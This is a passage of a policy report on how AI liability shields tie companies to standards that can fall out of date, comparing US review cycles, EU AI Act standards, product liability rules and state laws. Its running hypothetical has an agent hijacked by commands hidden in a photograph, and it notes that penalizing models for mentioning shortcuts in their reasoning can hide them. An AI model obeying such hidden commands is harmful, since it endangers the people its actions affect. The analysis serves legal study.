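Officials can also use the next review as a reason to wait. In 2011 EPA was preparing to tighten the ozone limit ahead of schedule, but President Obama asked it to withdraw the plan because he did not want states to start work on a limit that EPA would reconsider in 2013. EPA then missed the 2013 deadline, so the old limit stayed in place until 2015.

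Acting early also carries legal risk. EPA set its 2024 particle limit by reopening the 2020 review instead of starting a new one. In November 2025, under a new administration, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down that limit, arguing that the agency had skipped the thorough review the Act requires. A ruling on that ground would bring back the 2012 limit.

### Frequent renewal and slow revision

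| | Copyright exemptions | Air quality limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interval in the law | 3 years | 5 years |
| If officials do nothing | The exemption ends | The old limit stays |
| Who has to act | People who want to keep the exemption | People who want a new limit |
| Record | Eight intervals, one of them much too long | Eleven intervals, nine of them too long |
| Usual result | Renewal without changes | A different limit, in eight of eleven decisions |

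The copyright reviews have had one long delay, in 2009, when the Librarian of Congress needed nine more months and extended the existing exemptions in the meantime. An expiry date therefore puts pressure on officials only if they cannot easily postpone it.

The difference in punctuality probably has other causes besides the default. EPA has to assess thousands of scientific studies for each pollutant, and its decision can cost industry billions of dollars, while the Copyright Office can renew an uncontested exemption based on a two-paragraph petition. But when EPA is late, the companies that would have to pay for cleaner air lose nothing, so only people who breathe the polluted air have a reason to sue.

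Copyright exemptions expire unless someone applies to renew them, and that work falls to the people who use them, some of whom are volunteers or small nonprofits. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) reports that the group again applied to renew all the exemptions it had helped to win. Video game players with disabilities lost their exemption because nobody applied to renew it.

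Two reports by the Government Accountability Office give some evidence on whether required reviews lead to changes. *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered nine agencies that carried out more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules from 2001 to 2006. The most common outcome of reviews required by law was no change, while voluntary reviews more often led to further action. The second report, from 2014, examined 246 completed reviews from a program in which agencies picked the rules themselves. More than 90% led the agency to revise, clarify or remove part of a rule.

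These figures do not prove that required reviews are useless. Agencies that can choose which rules to review will pick ones they already want to change, whereas a fixed schedule also covers rules that still work well. The air quality reviews are required by law and usually changed the limit, perhaps because researchers had published a lot of new evidence during the long gaps between reviews. A high renewal rate is a problem only if officials renew things they should have changed, and neither report measured that.

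### A review date in an AI shield

A review date in an AI liability shield has force only if missing it has consequences or someone can make officials act. Suppose a state gives Larkfield a defense for following the 2023 edition of its safety standard and requires an agency to review the choice of edition by January 2028, but the agency does nothing.

If the law works like the Clean Air Act, Larkfield keeps its defense and still does not have to run the hidden-command test. A tenants' group could sue the agency if the statute allows it. At the pace of the 2015 ozone decision, the agency would decide in August 2030, and it could still keep the 2023 edition. If the statute gives nobody the right to sue, the agency may be free to ignore the review date.

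If the law works like section 1201, Larkfield's defense ends in January 2028 unless the agency renews it. The update lag for the hidden-command test, which engineers published in January 2026, would then be two years. Larkfield would have a strong incentive to apply for renewal on time, and an AI company can handle the paperwork much more easily than the gamers could. Expiry by default would therefore do less damage here than it does in copyright. Larkfield could still lose its protection through no fault of its own if the agency is slow, so legislators might allow one short extension while an application is pending.

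Streamlined renewal would be more dangerous for AI than for copyright. Larkfield could declare that nothing important had changed, and if nobody objected, the agency would renew the defense for the old edition. The agency could instead require Larkfield to list new attacks, tests and accidents since the last renewal, and to explain why the 2023 edition was still good enough. This would take more work than a two-paragraph form, but it would put the burden on the company that knows most about its product.

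Outside researchers could supply the opposing evidence, as the device manufacturers did in 2026. But they would need access to Larkfield's agent, and the Register's 2024 decision shows that a copyright exemption cannot give them that access. If Larkfield can close the accounts of people who find flaws, the agency may see no meaningful opposition even when the standard is badly out of date. A legislature could make renewal depend on whether the company lets independent researchers test its product.

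## European standards and the product liability rules behind them

In the European Union, a company that follows an official standard gets some protection from regulators but much less from claims by people its product injures. Authorities presume that a product is lawful if it follows a listed edition of a standard, and they update the list slowly. A separate directive on compensation can make the company pay for dangers discovered after the sale, even if the product followed the standard. Member states must apply a revised version, which covers AI, from December 9, 2026.

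### How a standard joins and leaves the official list

EU product laws set general requirements, such as adequate cybersecurity, and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three private standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a "harmonised standard". It then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission described these steps to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

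Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence. A company can use another method, but it must then show that its product meets the law.

Each listing names one dated edition, so it is a static reference. When the standards body issues a new edition, the old one keeps its legal effect until the Commission has checked the replacement and listed it. The Commission usually sets a later date for removing the old edition, and companies can use either edition in the meantime. After that date, the old edition no longer gives new products the presumption.

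The list can also change before a new edition is ready. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short of the law, it can file a formal objection. The Commission then consults national officials and decides whether to keep the listing, restrict it or withdraw it. In 2015, for example, it listed a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see. Companies and injured people cannot file an objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

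Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the European Commission reviews each edition of a standard before giving it legal force. It can also fix a bad standard without waiting for the committee that wrote it. But if nobody objects and no new edition appears, an outdated standard stays on the list.

### The AI Act's late standards

The AI Act of 2024 uses this approach for high-risk AI, which includes software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The same presumption applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, once standards for them exist.

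The Commission requested the first AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. A Council of the EU timeline shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month most of the high-risk rules were due to start. That would have left companies almost no time to put the standards into practice.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026 and the Commission listed it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The listing came almost three and a half years after the first request. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules on how it organizes its work, but not with the rules on whether a particular system is accurate or secure. The risk management standard was still a draft in May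 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity standard was planned for publication in January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*.

National members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard and later hold a formal vote on the final text. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft with a positive result in the first round skip the formal vote and go straight to publication. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The standard comes out sooner, but companies could earn the presumption by following an edition with flaws that reviewers have already reported.

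In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of standards, with these dates as the latest possible. The final text has only the fixed dates, so the rules will start even if some standards are still missing.

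#### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption. The Commission can do this only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, ignored part of the request or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no listed standard covers the requirement and that the Commission doesn't expect to list one within a reasonable period.

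The cybersecurity standard probably meets the first condition, given its planned date. The second is harder to satisfy while a draft is close to completion, so the fallback is more useful after a refusal than when a committee is slow. It is also designed for missing standards rather than outdated ones. If a listed cybersecurity standard became obsolete, the Commission would have to remove it from the list before using the fallback.

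When a standard arrives, the Commission must repeal any common specifications that cover the same requirements. It checks the standard before listing it, so it can refuse one that is weaker than those specifications.

#### Systems already on sale

The Digital Omnibus also clarified that if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without following the rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption has no end date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

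A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Its maker would have a reason to avoid a redesign, even one that made the tool fairer or more secure. A deadline for all older systems to comply would remove that incentive, but it would also force some companies to reassess products that work well.

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, and the Act does put a time limit on these certificates. They last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in other regulated products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Renewal requires a reassessment. But most Annex III systems need only an internal check by the company, so the time limit doesn't apply to them.

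Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the standards are written. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this. Transparency matters more for these standards than for an ordinary industry standard because the committee's choices determine what regulators will presume to be lawful.

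### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, before any harmonised standard for such models existed. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm.

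Signing the code is weaker evidence of compliance than following a listed standard. A developer may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, but the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can still ask whether the developer has kept its commitments. Developers that do not use the code must show by other adequate means that they comply, so signing mainly saves a developer from designing and defending its own method.

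The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate and must regularly monitor whether it achieves its aims. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage updates to the code where appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. The Act does not set a review interval, and the code does not lapse if nobody reviews it.

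Developers can rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published". That could take years, because the Commission's request for AI standards covers the requirements for high-risk systems. A standard would give developers a stronger legal position than the code does, but it would replace a flexible text with a dated edition, which could lengthen the update lag.

The code is flexible because its safety chapter has a moving test. Each signatory writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, much like the company policies that Anthropic and others already publish. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarize the main duties:

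- The developer must keep its framework state of the art, and review it every 12 months after a model goes on the market or sooner if there is a clear need.
- It must test its models with evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art".
- If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
- It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

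If researchers publish a better evaluation in January, a signatory should consider it at its next review, even if nobody has amended the code. In theory, the delay is at most about a year. This also matters outside Europe because an Illinois immunity bill borrows EU requirements.

The duty also addresses Singhal's objection that, under company frameworks, developers set their own standards for whether their safeguards are sufficient. Under the code, a developer that loosened its framework would have to explain why the new version was still state of the art. But the AI Office can challenge that explanation only if it knows the state of the art, and some of the best tests may be secret.

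### What an injured person has to prove

Regulators enforce the AI Act and can fine a company or order changes, but they do not compensate victims. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985, covers compensation for defective products. It makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, and counts AI and other software as products. Victims can claim for psychological harm as well as physical injury, according to Inside Privacy.

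The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved this date from December 9. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification may bring one under the new directive.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If she shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. A company that complied gets no matching presumption. Its compliance is evidence of safety, as in an ordinary US negligence case, but the court can still find a defect.

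The directive also gives companies a defense if a defect results from obeying a legal requirement. Following a harmonised standard would not normally qualify, because the standard is voluntary. A company could have added a safeguard that the standard omitted, so the law did not force it to sell an unsafe product.

Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Both rules ease the difficulty of proving a case that NTIA described in the United States.

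#### The defense based on scientific knowledge

Under the development risk defense, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defense depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not on what the company knew or what its competitors usually did.

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant time was when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive extends it to the period when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, which includes the time when the manufacturer can still send software updates. The manufacturer therefore has to keep up with new research after the sale. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, though generally not if the owner received the update and did not install it.

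A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because its maker later releases an improved version. A victim who shows that a competitor's agent has a stronger filter must also show that an agent without that filter was less safe than people could reasonably expect.

Member states have some freedom to limit the defense. Finland will continue to exclude it, so companies there are liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

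### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive takes effect through national law, and in late summer 2026 Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished implementing it.

| Status in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
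| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The number may have grown since then, because the German, Slovak and Dutch parliaments were already considering bills and expected to adopt them in the fall. But a country that started drafting in August is unlikely to meet the December deadline.

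If a country is late, its old product liability law remains in place. Victims generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Someone injured by an AI agent in Spain might therefore have a weaker claim than someone injured by the same agent in Lithuania. The victim could also try to sue the state for its delay, but that would be another difficult case.

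### One accident, two answers

Suppose Larkfield sells its building agent to a landlord in Lithuania. Assume that the agent counts as high-risk under Annex III and follows a listed cybersecurity standard, and that Larkfield can update it remotely. The standard does not cover commands hidden in photographs, because nobody has yet thought of that attack.

| Date | Event | Presumption with the regulator | Defense based on scientific knowledge |
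|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Larkfield puts the agent on the market | Yes | Available |
| June 2028 | Researchers publish the attack and a cheap filter that stops it | Yes | No longer available for later accidents |
| March 2029 | An attacker uses a photograph to shut off the ventilation, and a tenant is poisoned | Yes | Fails |
| June 2031 | The standards body requires the filter in a new edition | Yes | Fails |
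| September 2031 | The Commission lists the new edition, with an 18-month overlap | Yes, under either edition | Fails |
| March 2033 | The old edition leaves the list | Not for new sales under the old edition | Fails |

The three months between the new edition and its listing match the time the Commission took for EN 18286. The other periods are assumptions.

After the accident, Lithuania's regulator would start by presuming that the agent met the cybersecurity requirements covered by the standard. Larkfield would have a good argument against a fine for leaving out the filter. But the regulator can order a company to remove a danger even if the system complies with the Act, so it could make Larkfield install the filter at once. Larkfield might also have breached its duty to monitor its systems after sale, because it ignored the researchers' warning. Lithuania could also file a formal objection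 to the standard. If it does not, new sales under the old edition would still get the presumption until March 2033, an update lag of four years and nine months.

In the damages suit, the tenant does not have to prove that Larkfield was careless. She would argue that people are entitled to expect protection from a published attack when a cheap filter can stop it. Larkfield could present its compliance with the standard as evidence that the agent was safe enough, and point out that the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. The tenant would probably win, because she is complaining about a specific flaw that Larkfield had nine months to fix. The defense based on scientific knowledge would not help Larkfield, since the flaw was public while it still controlled the agent.

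If the attack had happened in May 2028, the result could be different, because Larkfield could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw yet. It would have to prove this, and similar attacks on other agents might weaken its case. Because the defense depends on knowledge of the defect rather than of a remedy, it would fail if researchers had described the attack in 2027, even if they had found no way to stop it.

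An accident a week after the researchers' announcement would be harder to judge. The defense has no grace period, so Larkfield could not use it even while still testing the filter. Larkfield would instead have to argue that people cannot reasonably expect a fix within a week. A US legislature that copied this rule could avoid the uncertainty by giving companies a short, stated period to respond to a published danger.

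### Is "state of the art" too unpredictable?

A developer can object that it cannot know in advance what the code's state-of-the-art test requires. Researchers disagree about which evaluations are best, and a regulator may settle the question only after something has gone wrong. A small developer may also be unable to match the tests a much larger competitor runs. When Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, it complained of legal uncertainties for developers, though its statement did not single out the state-of-the-art test.

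The objection has some merit, because newer practices are not always better. A developer might once have thought it state of the art to penalize a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, but training experiments suggest that this can hide the shortcuts instead of preventing them. A company that waited for better evidence before adopting the practice would have been right. A regulator cannot determine from the term "state-of-the-art" alone how much evidence a new practice needs before everyone should adopt it.

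Supporters of the test can reply that the companies it covers are well placed to follow it. The safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, and these developers employ many of the researchers who establish the state of the art. The annual review also gives them a regular time to decide whether to adopt a new method, and they can record why they rejected one. If a regulator accepts a reasonable written explanation, developers do not have to predict which side of a scientific dispute will prove right.

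Officials can make the test more predictable by explaining what they expect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for another part of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the wording, compares practices in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. A similar guide to evaluations would help smaller developers most. The AI Office would have to update it often and say clearly that following last year's guide is not enough if a serious new danger has become known.

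The case for a moving test is strongest when a company can fix a known flaw cheaply and remotely, as Larkfield could, and weaker when experts still disagree about whether a new method works. A fixed standard would give Larkfield more certainty in both situations, but in the first the tenant would bear the loss from a flaw the company could have fixed.

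## State AI laws that point to the latest NIST framework

Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, refers to "the most recent version" of a NIST document, whereas the EU lists one dated edition of a standard at a time. If NIST publishes a new version, the legal test in Texas changes the same day, and no state official reviews it first. Colorado put a similar reference into a 2024 law but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

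A dynamic reference keeps the law as current as NIST's work, but it does not ensure that the law becomes stricter. NIST is now revising its main AI framework, and the White House has told it to remove some subjects.

### What the Texas defense covers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) bans a short list of AI uses. For example, a company may not develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime. Most of the bans that apply to companies depend on intent, so a company rarely breaks the law through carelessness alone.

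Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation. The attorney general must first notify the company in writing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem within 60 days and documents how. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

A company that the attorney general sues has a defense if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

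- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave
- by following guidelines from a state agency
- through an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognized framework

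Under the law's text, following NIST's framework matters only for the last of the four routes to this defense, and it is not enough by itself. Short summaries, including Fryc's, describe the defense more broadly, as one for companies that follow the framework.

Suppose Larkfield also sells software that screens tenants, and one of its managers secretly sets it to reject applicants of one religion. If Larkfield's engineers discover the setting through testing, the company has a defense whatever framework it follows. If its lawyers discover it during an internal review, the company must also show that it substantially complied with a framework. If Larkfield never discovers it, the company has no defense under this clause, even if it followed all of NIST's profile.

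Testing and internal review are hard to separate because a good internal review usually includes some testing. A company with an outdated framework would therefore try to describe its discovery as the result of a test, and it may lose no legal protection for using the old framework.

More seriously, the clause requires a company to discover the violation but not to fix it. Under a literal reading, Larkfield could find the manager's setting, leave it on, ignore the attorney general's notice and still have a defense. A judge would have good reason to resist that reading, since the 60-day notice shows that legislators expected companies to correct violations. Colorado's 2024 defense required a company both to discover and to cure the violation. Texas's drafters seem to have adapted that wording but left out the cure requirement.

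The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". But the chapter imposes no duty of reasonable care, so it is unclear what the presumption is for. It may be left over from an earlier draft.

None of this would affect a lawsuit by Ana Ortiz, the tenant whom Larkfield's building agent injured. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the act, and its defense applies only in the attorney general's cases. In her suit, following NIST's profile would only be evidence of reasonable care. An outdated framework can therefore prevent Texas from collecting a penalty, but it does not deprive an injured person of compensation.

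### No time to switch

Texas gives companies no grace period for a new version of the profile. Suppose NIST published one on March 1, 2027, and Larkfield's lawyers found the manager's setting on March 10. Larkfield would have to show that it substantially complied with a nine-day-old document. Ohio would have given it a year to comply, and so would Texas's data-breach law, which the same legislature passed in 2025.

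The act also leaves open which date determines the latest version of the framework. It could be the date of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit, and these may be years apart.

Without a grace period, the update lag is shorter and in principle is only the time NIST takes to revise its framework. But no company can rewrite its program overnight, so judges could treat compliance with the previous version as "substantial" for a while, which would amount to a grace period of unknown length. A stated period of six months or a year would give companies more certainty and probably delay few improvements.

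### A choice among frameworks

Instead of NIST's profile, a Texas company can rely on "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", such as the international standard ISO 42001. The act does not list the recognized frameworks, and it does not specify who decides which ones count or which nation has to recognize them.

It is also unclear whether "most recent version" applies to these alternatives. The phrase could require a company to follow the latest version of whichever framework it picks, or it could apply only to NIST's profile, which would let a company use an old edition of another framework. Under the second reading, if NIST tightened its profile, a company could switch to NIST's general AI framework of 2023 and call that "another" recognized framework.

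Even if every framework has to be current, letting companies choose among them can delay new requirements. Suppose three frameworks qualify, and their publishers adopt the test for hidden commands one, three and five years after engineers discover it. A company that can switch among the frameworks can skip the test for five years.

*Update lag with a choice of frameworks = lag of the slowest framework that still qualifies*

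Few companies would change their whole program to avoid one test, because switching is expensive. But a new company choosing its first framework has no switching costs, so it has a strong incentive to pick the least demanding one.

There are still good arguments for letting companies choose between frameworks. A company that sells in several countries may already follow ISO 42001, and a second framework could add paperwork without making its products safer. A choice also protects companies from a sudden change in any one framework, which matters more in a state with no grace period.

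Colorado's 2024 law accepted another recognized framework only if it was at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements. This would have ruled out the weakest frameworks, but a company could not have been sure its framework was equivalent until a court agreed.

### General advice and specific tests

NIST's AI framework describes how an organization should manage risk rather than which safeguards it should build. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories and subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so a hospital and a landlord can both use it. Because the framework is so general, it goes out of date slowly, but it is also a loose test of whether a particular product was safe.

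The generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), is more concrete. It is a companion to the framework and covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 kinds of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. One is red-teaming against prompt injection, the type of attack that made Larkfield's agent shut off the ventilation. According to the profile, attackers can hide the injected commands in documents and other data.

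A company that ignored hidden commands would therefore have trouble claiming that it followed that suggestion. But the profile does not set a number of tests or a failure rate at which a company should stop selling the product. A company can also substantially comply with more than 200 suggestions while skipping some, so if Larkfield had skipped this one and followed most of the others, it could plausibly argue that it met Texas's standard.

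The looseness lets Larkfield replace a weak test with a better one and still comply, which a company under a detailed static reference might not be able to do. But it also means the latest version of the profile may not rule out the practice that caused the harm.

### Where NIST's documents stand

NIST released the general framework before most companies had used a chatbot and has not yet replaced either document, according to the dates in its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

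| Document | Date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 26, 2023 | NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI profile | July 26, 2024 | First edition |
| Profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note, April 7, 2026 | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Draft | NIST is reviewing comments |

Texas's law names only the generative AI profile, so the two newer projects will not change the law's test. NIST had not published a second edition of the profile by June 2026. In the same period, Anthropic revised its safety policy seven times. If a publisher rarely issues new versions, a law that points to the latest version works much like one that points to a fixed version.

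NIST originally expected to formally review the general framework by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as in progress.

### When the latest version is narrower

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that companies that rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against those risks. A legal defense gives them no reason to do so.

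Suppose a company tests whether people can use its chatbot to mass-produce false election stories, because the NIST framework it follows treats misinformation as a risk. If NIST then publishes a version that omits misinformation, the company can stop testing and still comply with the latest version. Had the law referred only to the old version, stopping the tests could have put the company's defense at risk.

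The Action Plan's instruction may never affect the Texas standard, because it names the general framework and NIST could leave the generative AI profile unchanged. But the profile is a companion to the framework, and three of the 12 risks it lists concern the integrity of information, harmful bias and environmental effects. If NIST revised the profile to match the framework, it could remove guidance on bias from the standard in a Texas law that bans intentional discrimination.

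Whether these cuts would weaken the framework is as much a political question as a technical one. The White House presented them as a defense of free speech and wanted government-purchased AI to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Someone who shares that view could call the new version an improvement. But Texas's legislators did not decide to adopt the cuts, since the governor signed their act on June 22, 2025, a month before the Action Plan appeared.

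Earlier politics also shaped the profile, since NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden. Outsiders had some influence over the general framework, because NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. They would find it harder to influence a change that the White House had already decided on. Texas has no procedure for refusing such a change, and the AI council created by its act may not issue binding rules or guidance.

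Legislators could write a one-way reference, which would accept a new version of the framework only if it required at least as much as the old one. That would block politically motivated cuts, but also useful ones. For example, if an early edition had advised companies to penalize a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, deleting that advice would look like a weakening, though training experiments suggest that dropping it would make models easier to monitor. Someone has to judge which deletions are improvements, which a statutory formula can't do.

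#### A framework with a new name

NIST could also change the framework's title. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in their reports and policy documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order does not change existing statutes or require agencies to rewrite old documents.

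NIST has applied the new term unevenly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name the day after the order. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* uses the new term for the cybersecurity project, even for meetings held months before the order, but the draft's title still contains "Artificial Intelligence".

Texas's act quotes the full title of NIST's generative AI profile. If NIST changed the title of the next edition, a company that preferred the 2024 edition could argue that the act still referred to it, because no later document had the quoted title. A court would probably reject that argument, just as it would probably treat NIST's renamed cybersecurity framework as the one in Ohio's list. Adding "or any successor document" to the act would remove the ambiguity.

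### Colorado's repealed duty and defense

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first state law to require companies to adopt a risk management framework for AI. According to Fryc, deployers had to run a risk management program that aligned with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or another recognized framework. Developers, deployers and others could also use compliance with a framework as part of an affirmative defense if the attorney general sued them.

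Colorado's law made the framework harder to ignore by tying it to both a deployer's duty and its defense. A deployer there would have broken the law by having no framework at all, whereas a Texas company that skips NIST's profile loses only one route to a defense. But the combination also weakened the defense as an incentive, because a deployer that did what the law already required would have met the framework condition without any extra safety work. If NIST had narrowed its framework, both the duty and the conditions for the defense could have become easier to satisfy at the same time.

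Colorado never tested this approach. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and a policy working group then proposed revisions that did not mention outside standards. In May 2026, SB 26-189 removed both the duty and the defense.

Opponents had objected to the law from the beginning, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with reservations, warning that it would create a complex compliance regime and could hurt technology companies in the state. Consumer and labor groups wanted to keep strong duties because people who are denied a job or a loan by software can seldom find out why. The debate was mostly about those duties, and the defense was removed along with them.

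The defense would not have helped much without the duty, since it protected companies only from the attorney general. But its conditions were better drafted than those in Texas. A company had to find the violation, fix it and follow an equally or more rigorous framework.

### Other ways to choose the standard

Legislators elsewhere have proposed several variations. Fryc compares their bills, which differ mainly in who decides whether a framework is good enough.

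| Bill | What it would offer or require | Who judges the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2157 | Presumed compliance for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO 42001 | A court, if a company uses another standard "of similar rigor" |
| New York S 1169 | A duty to follow NIST's framework or another designated standard | The attorney general |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Protection from product liability suits | A court, applying "industry best practices" |

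Washington's bill would presume that a developer or deployer following NIST's framework or ISO 42001 complies with the statute. It would also add a separate rebuttable presumption for deployers, with an equivalence test like the one in Colorado's law, so a company could not pick a much weaker framework. Evidence that the latest NIST version had dropped an important subject could help rebut this second presumption, but it would be irrelevant in Texas.

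New York's bill would let the attorney general designate other standards. This would give companies a definite answer about which frameworks count and let the state respond faster than its legislature can. But as Fryc describes the bill, a company could follow either NIST's framework or a designated standard, so the attorney general could add options but not remove NIST's. Adding options never forces a company to do more. An official who could also strike a framework from the list, as the European Commission can with a harmonised standard, would have real control over the update lag. The risk is that a new attorney general could strike a framework for political reasons.

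The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills matter most to people like Ortiz because they would limit private lawsuits. Developers would have to test their systems in line with best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would list the product's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks, the red-teaming results, and the steps taken in response to those results.

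The data sheet could be more useful than the best-practice wording. If Larkfield's sheet listed only tests of typed commands, the attorney general could see what was missing before anyone was hurt. But the state would need staff to read these filings, and they would learn little from a 2026 sheet about an agent that Larkfield had changed a dozen times since. Deployers could meet the same bills' requirements more easily, since they would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

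Some states have used outside standards without offering a shield. California makes frontier developers disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to develop a risk management framework, and to consider outside standards when they do. An obsolete standard does less damage in these laws because following it doesn't protect companies from lawsuits, but companies also get less in return for their safety work.

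Two Illinois bills on frontier models, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would require any later amendment or rule under them to take account of national and international standards. They would not require officials to update the law.

### Expiry dates in Utah and Texas

Utah's entire Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires companies to disclose their use of generative AI in some dealings with consumers, was due to expire in May 2025. In that spring's session, legislators extended the act to July 2027, narrowed the disclosure duty, and added a safe harbor for companies whose AI identifies itself clearly throughout a conversation.

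Utah's first deadline thus coincided with a real revision, whereas Congress extended the federal threat-sharing law three times without one. But when a whole statute expires, the public and the companies both lose their protections, so a company that dislikes the disclosure duty has little reason to ask for renewal.

Texas's act also has a time limit, which applies to its testing program rather than its defense. The state can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without the usual licenses, and officials cannot punish the company during the test for breaking rules the state has waived. The state cannot waive the act's own bans on discrimination and other misuse. The company must report quarterly on the system's performance, its risks and consumer feedback, and officials can remove the company from the program if the system poses an undue risk.

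This gives the state much more recent evidence about a product than a framework would. But the agency in charge can extend a test for "good cause", and the act does not limit the length or number of a company's extensions.

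## Proposed immunity for AI developers

Texas's defense works only against the state's attorney general. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead protect AI developers from lawsuits by the people their products harm. An Illinois bill covers catastrophes, a US Senate bill covers errors in tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, and a plan by the policy researcher Dean Ball covers harm caused by customers who misuse a model.

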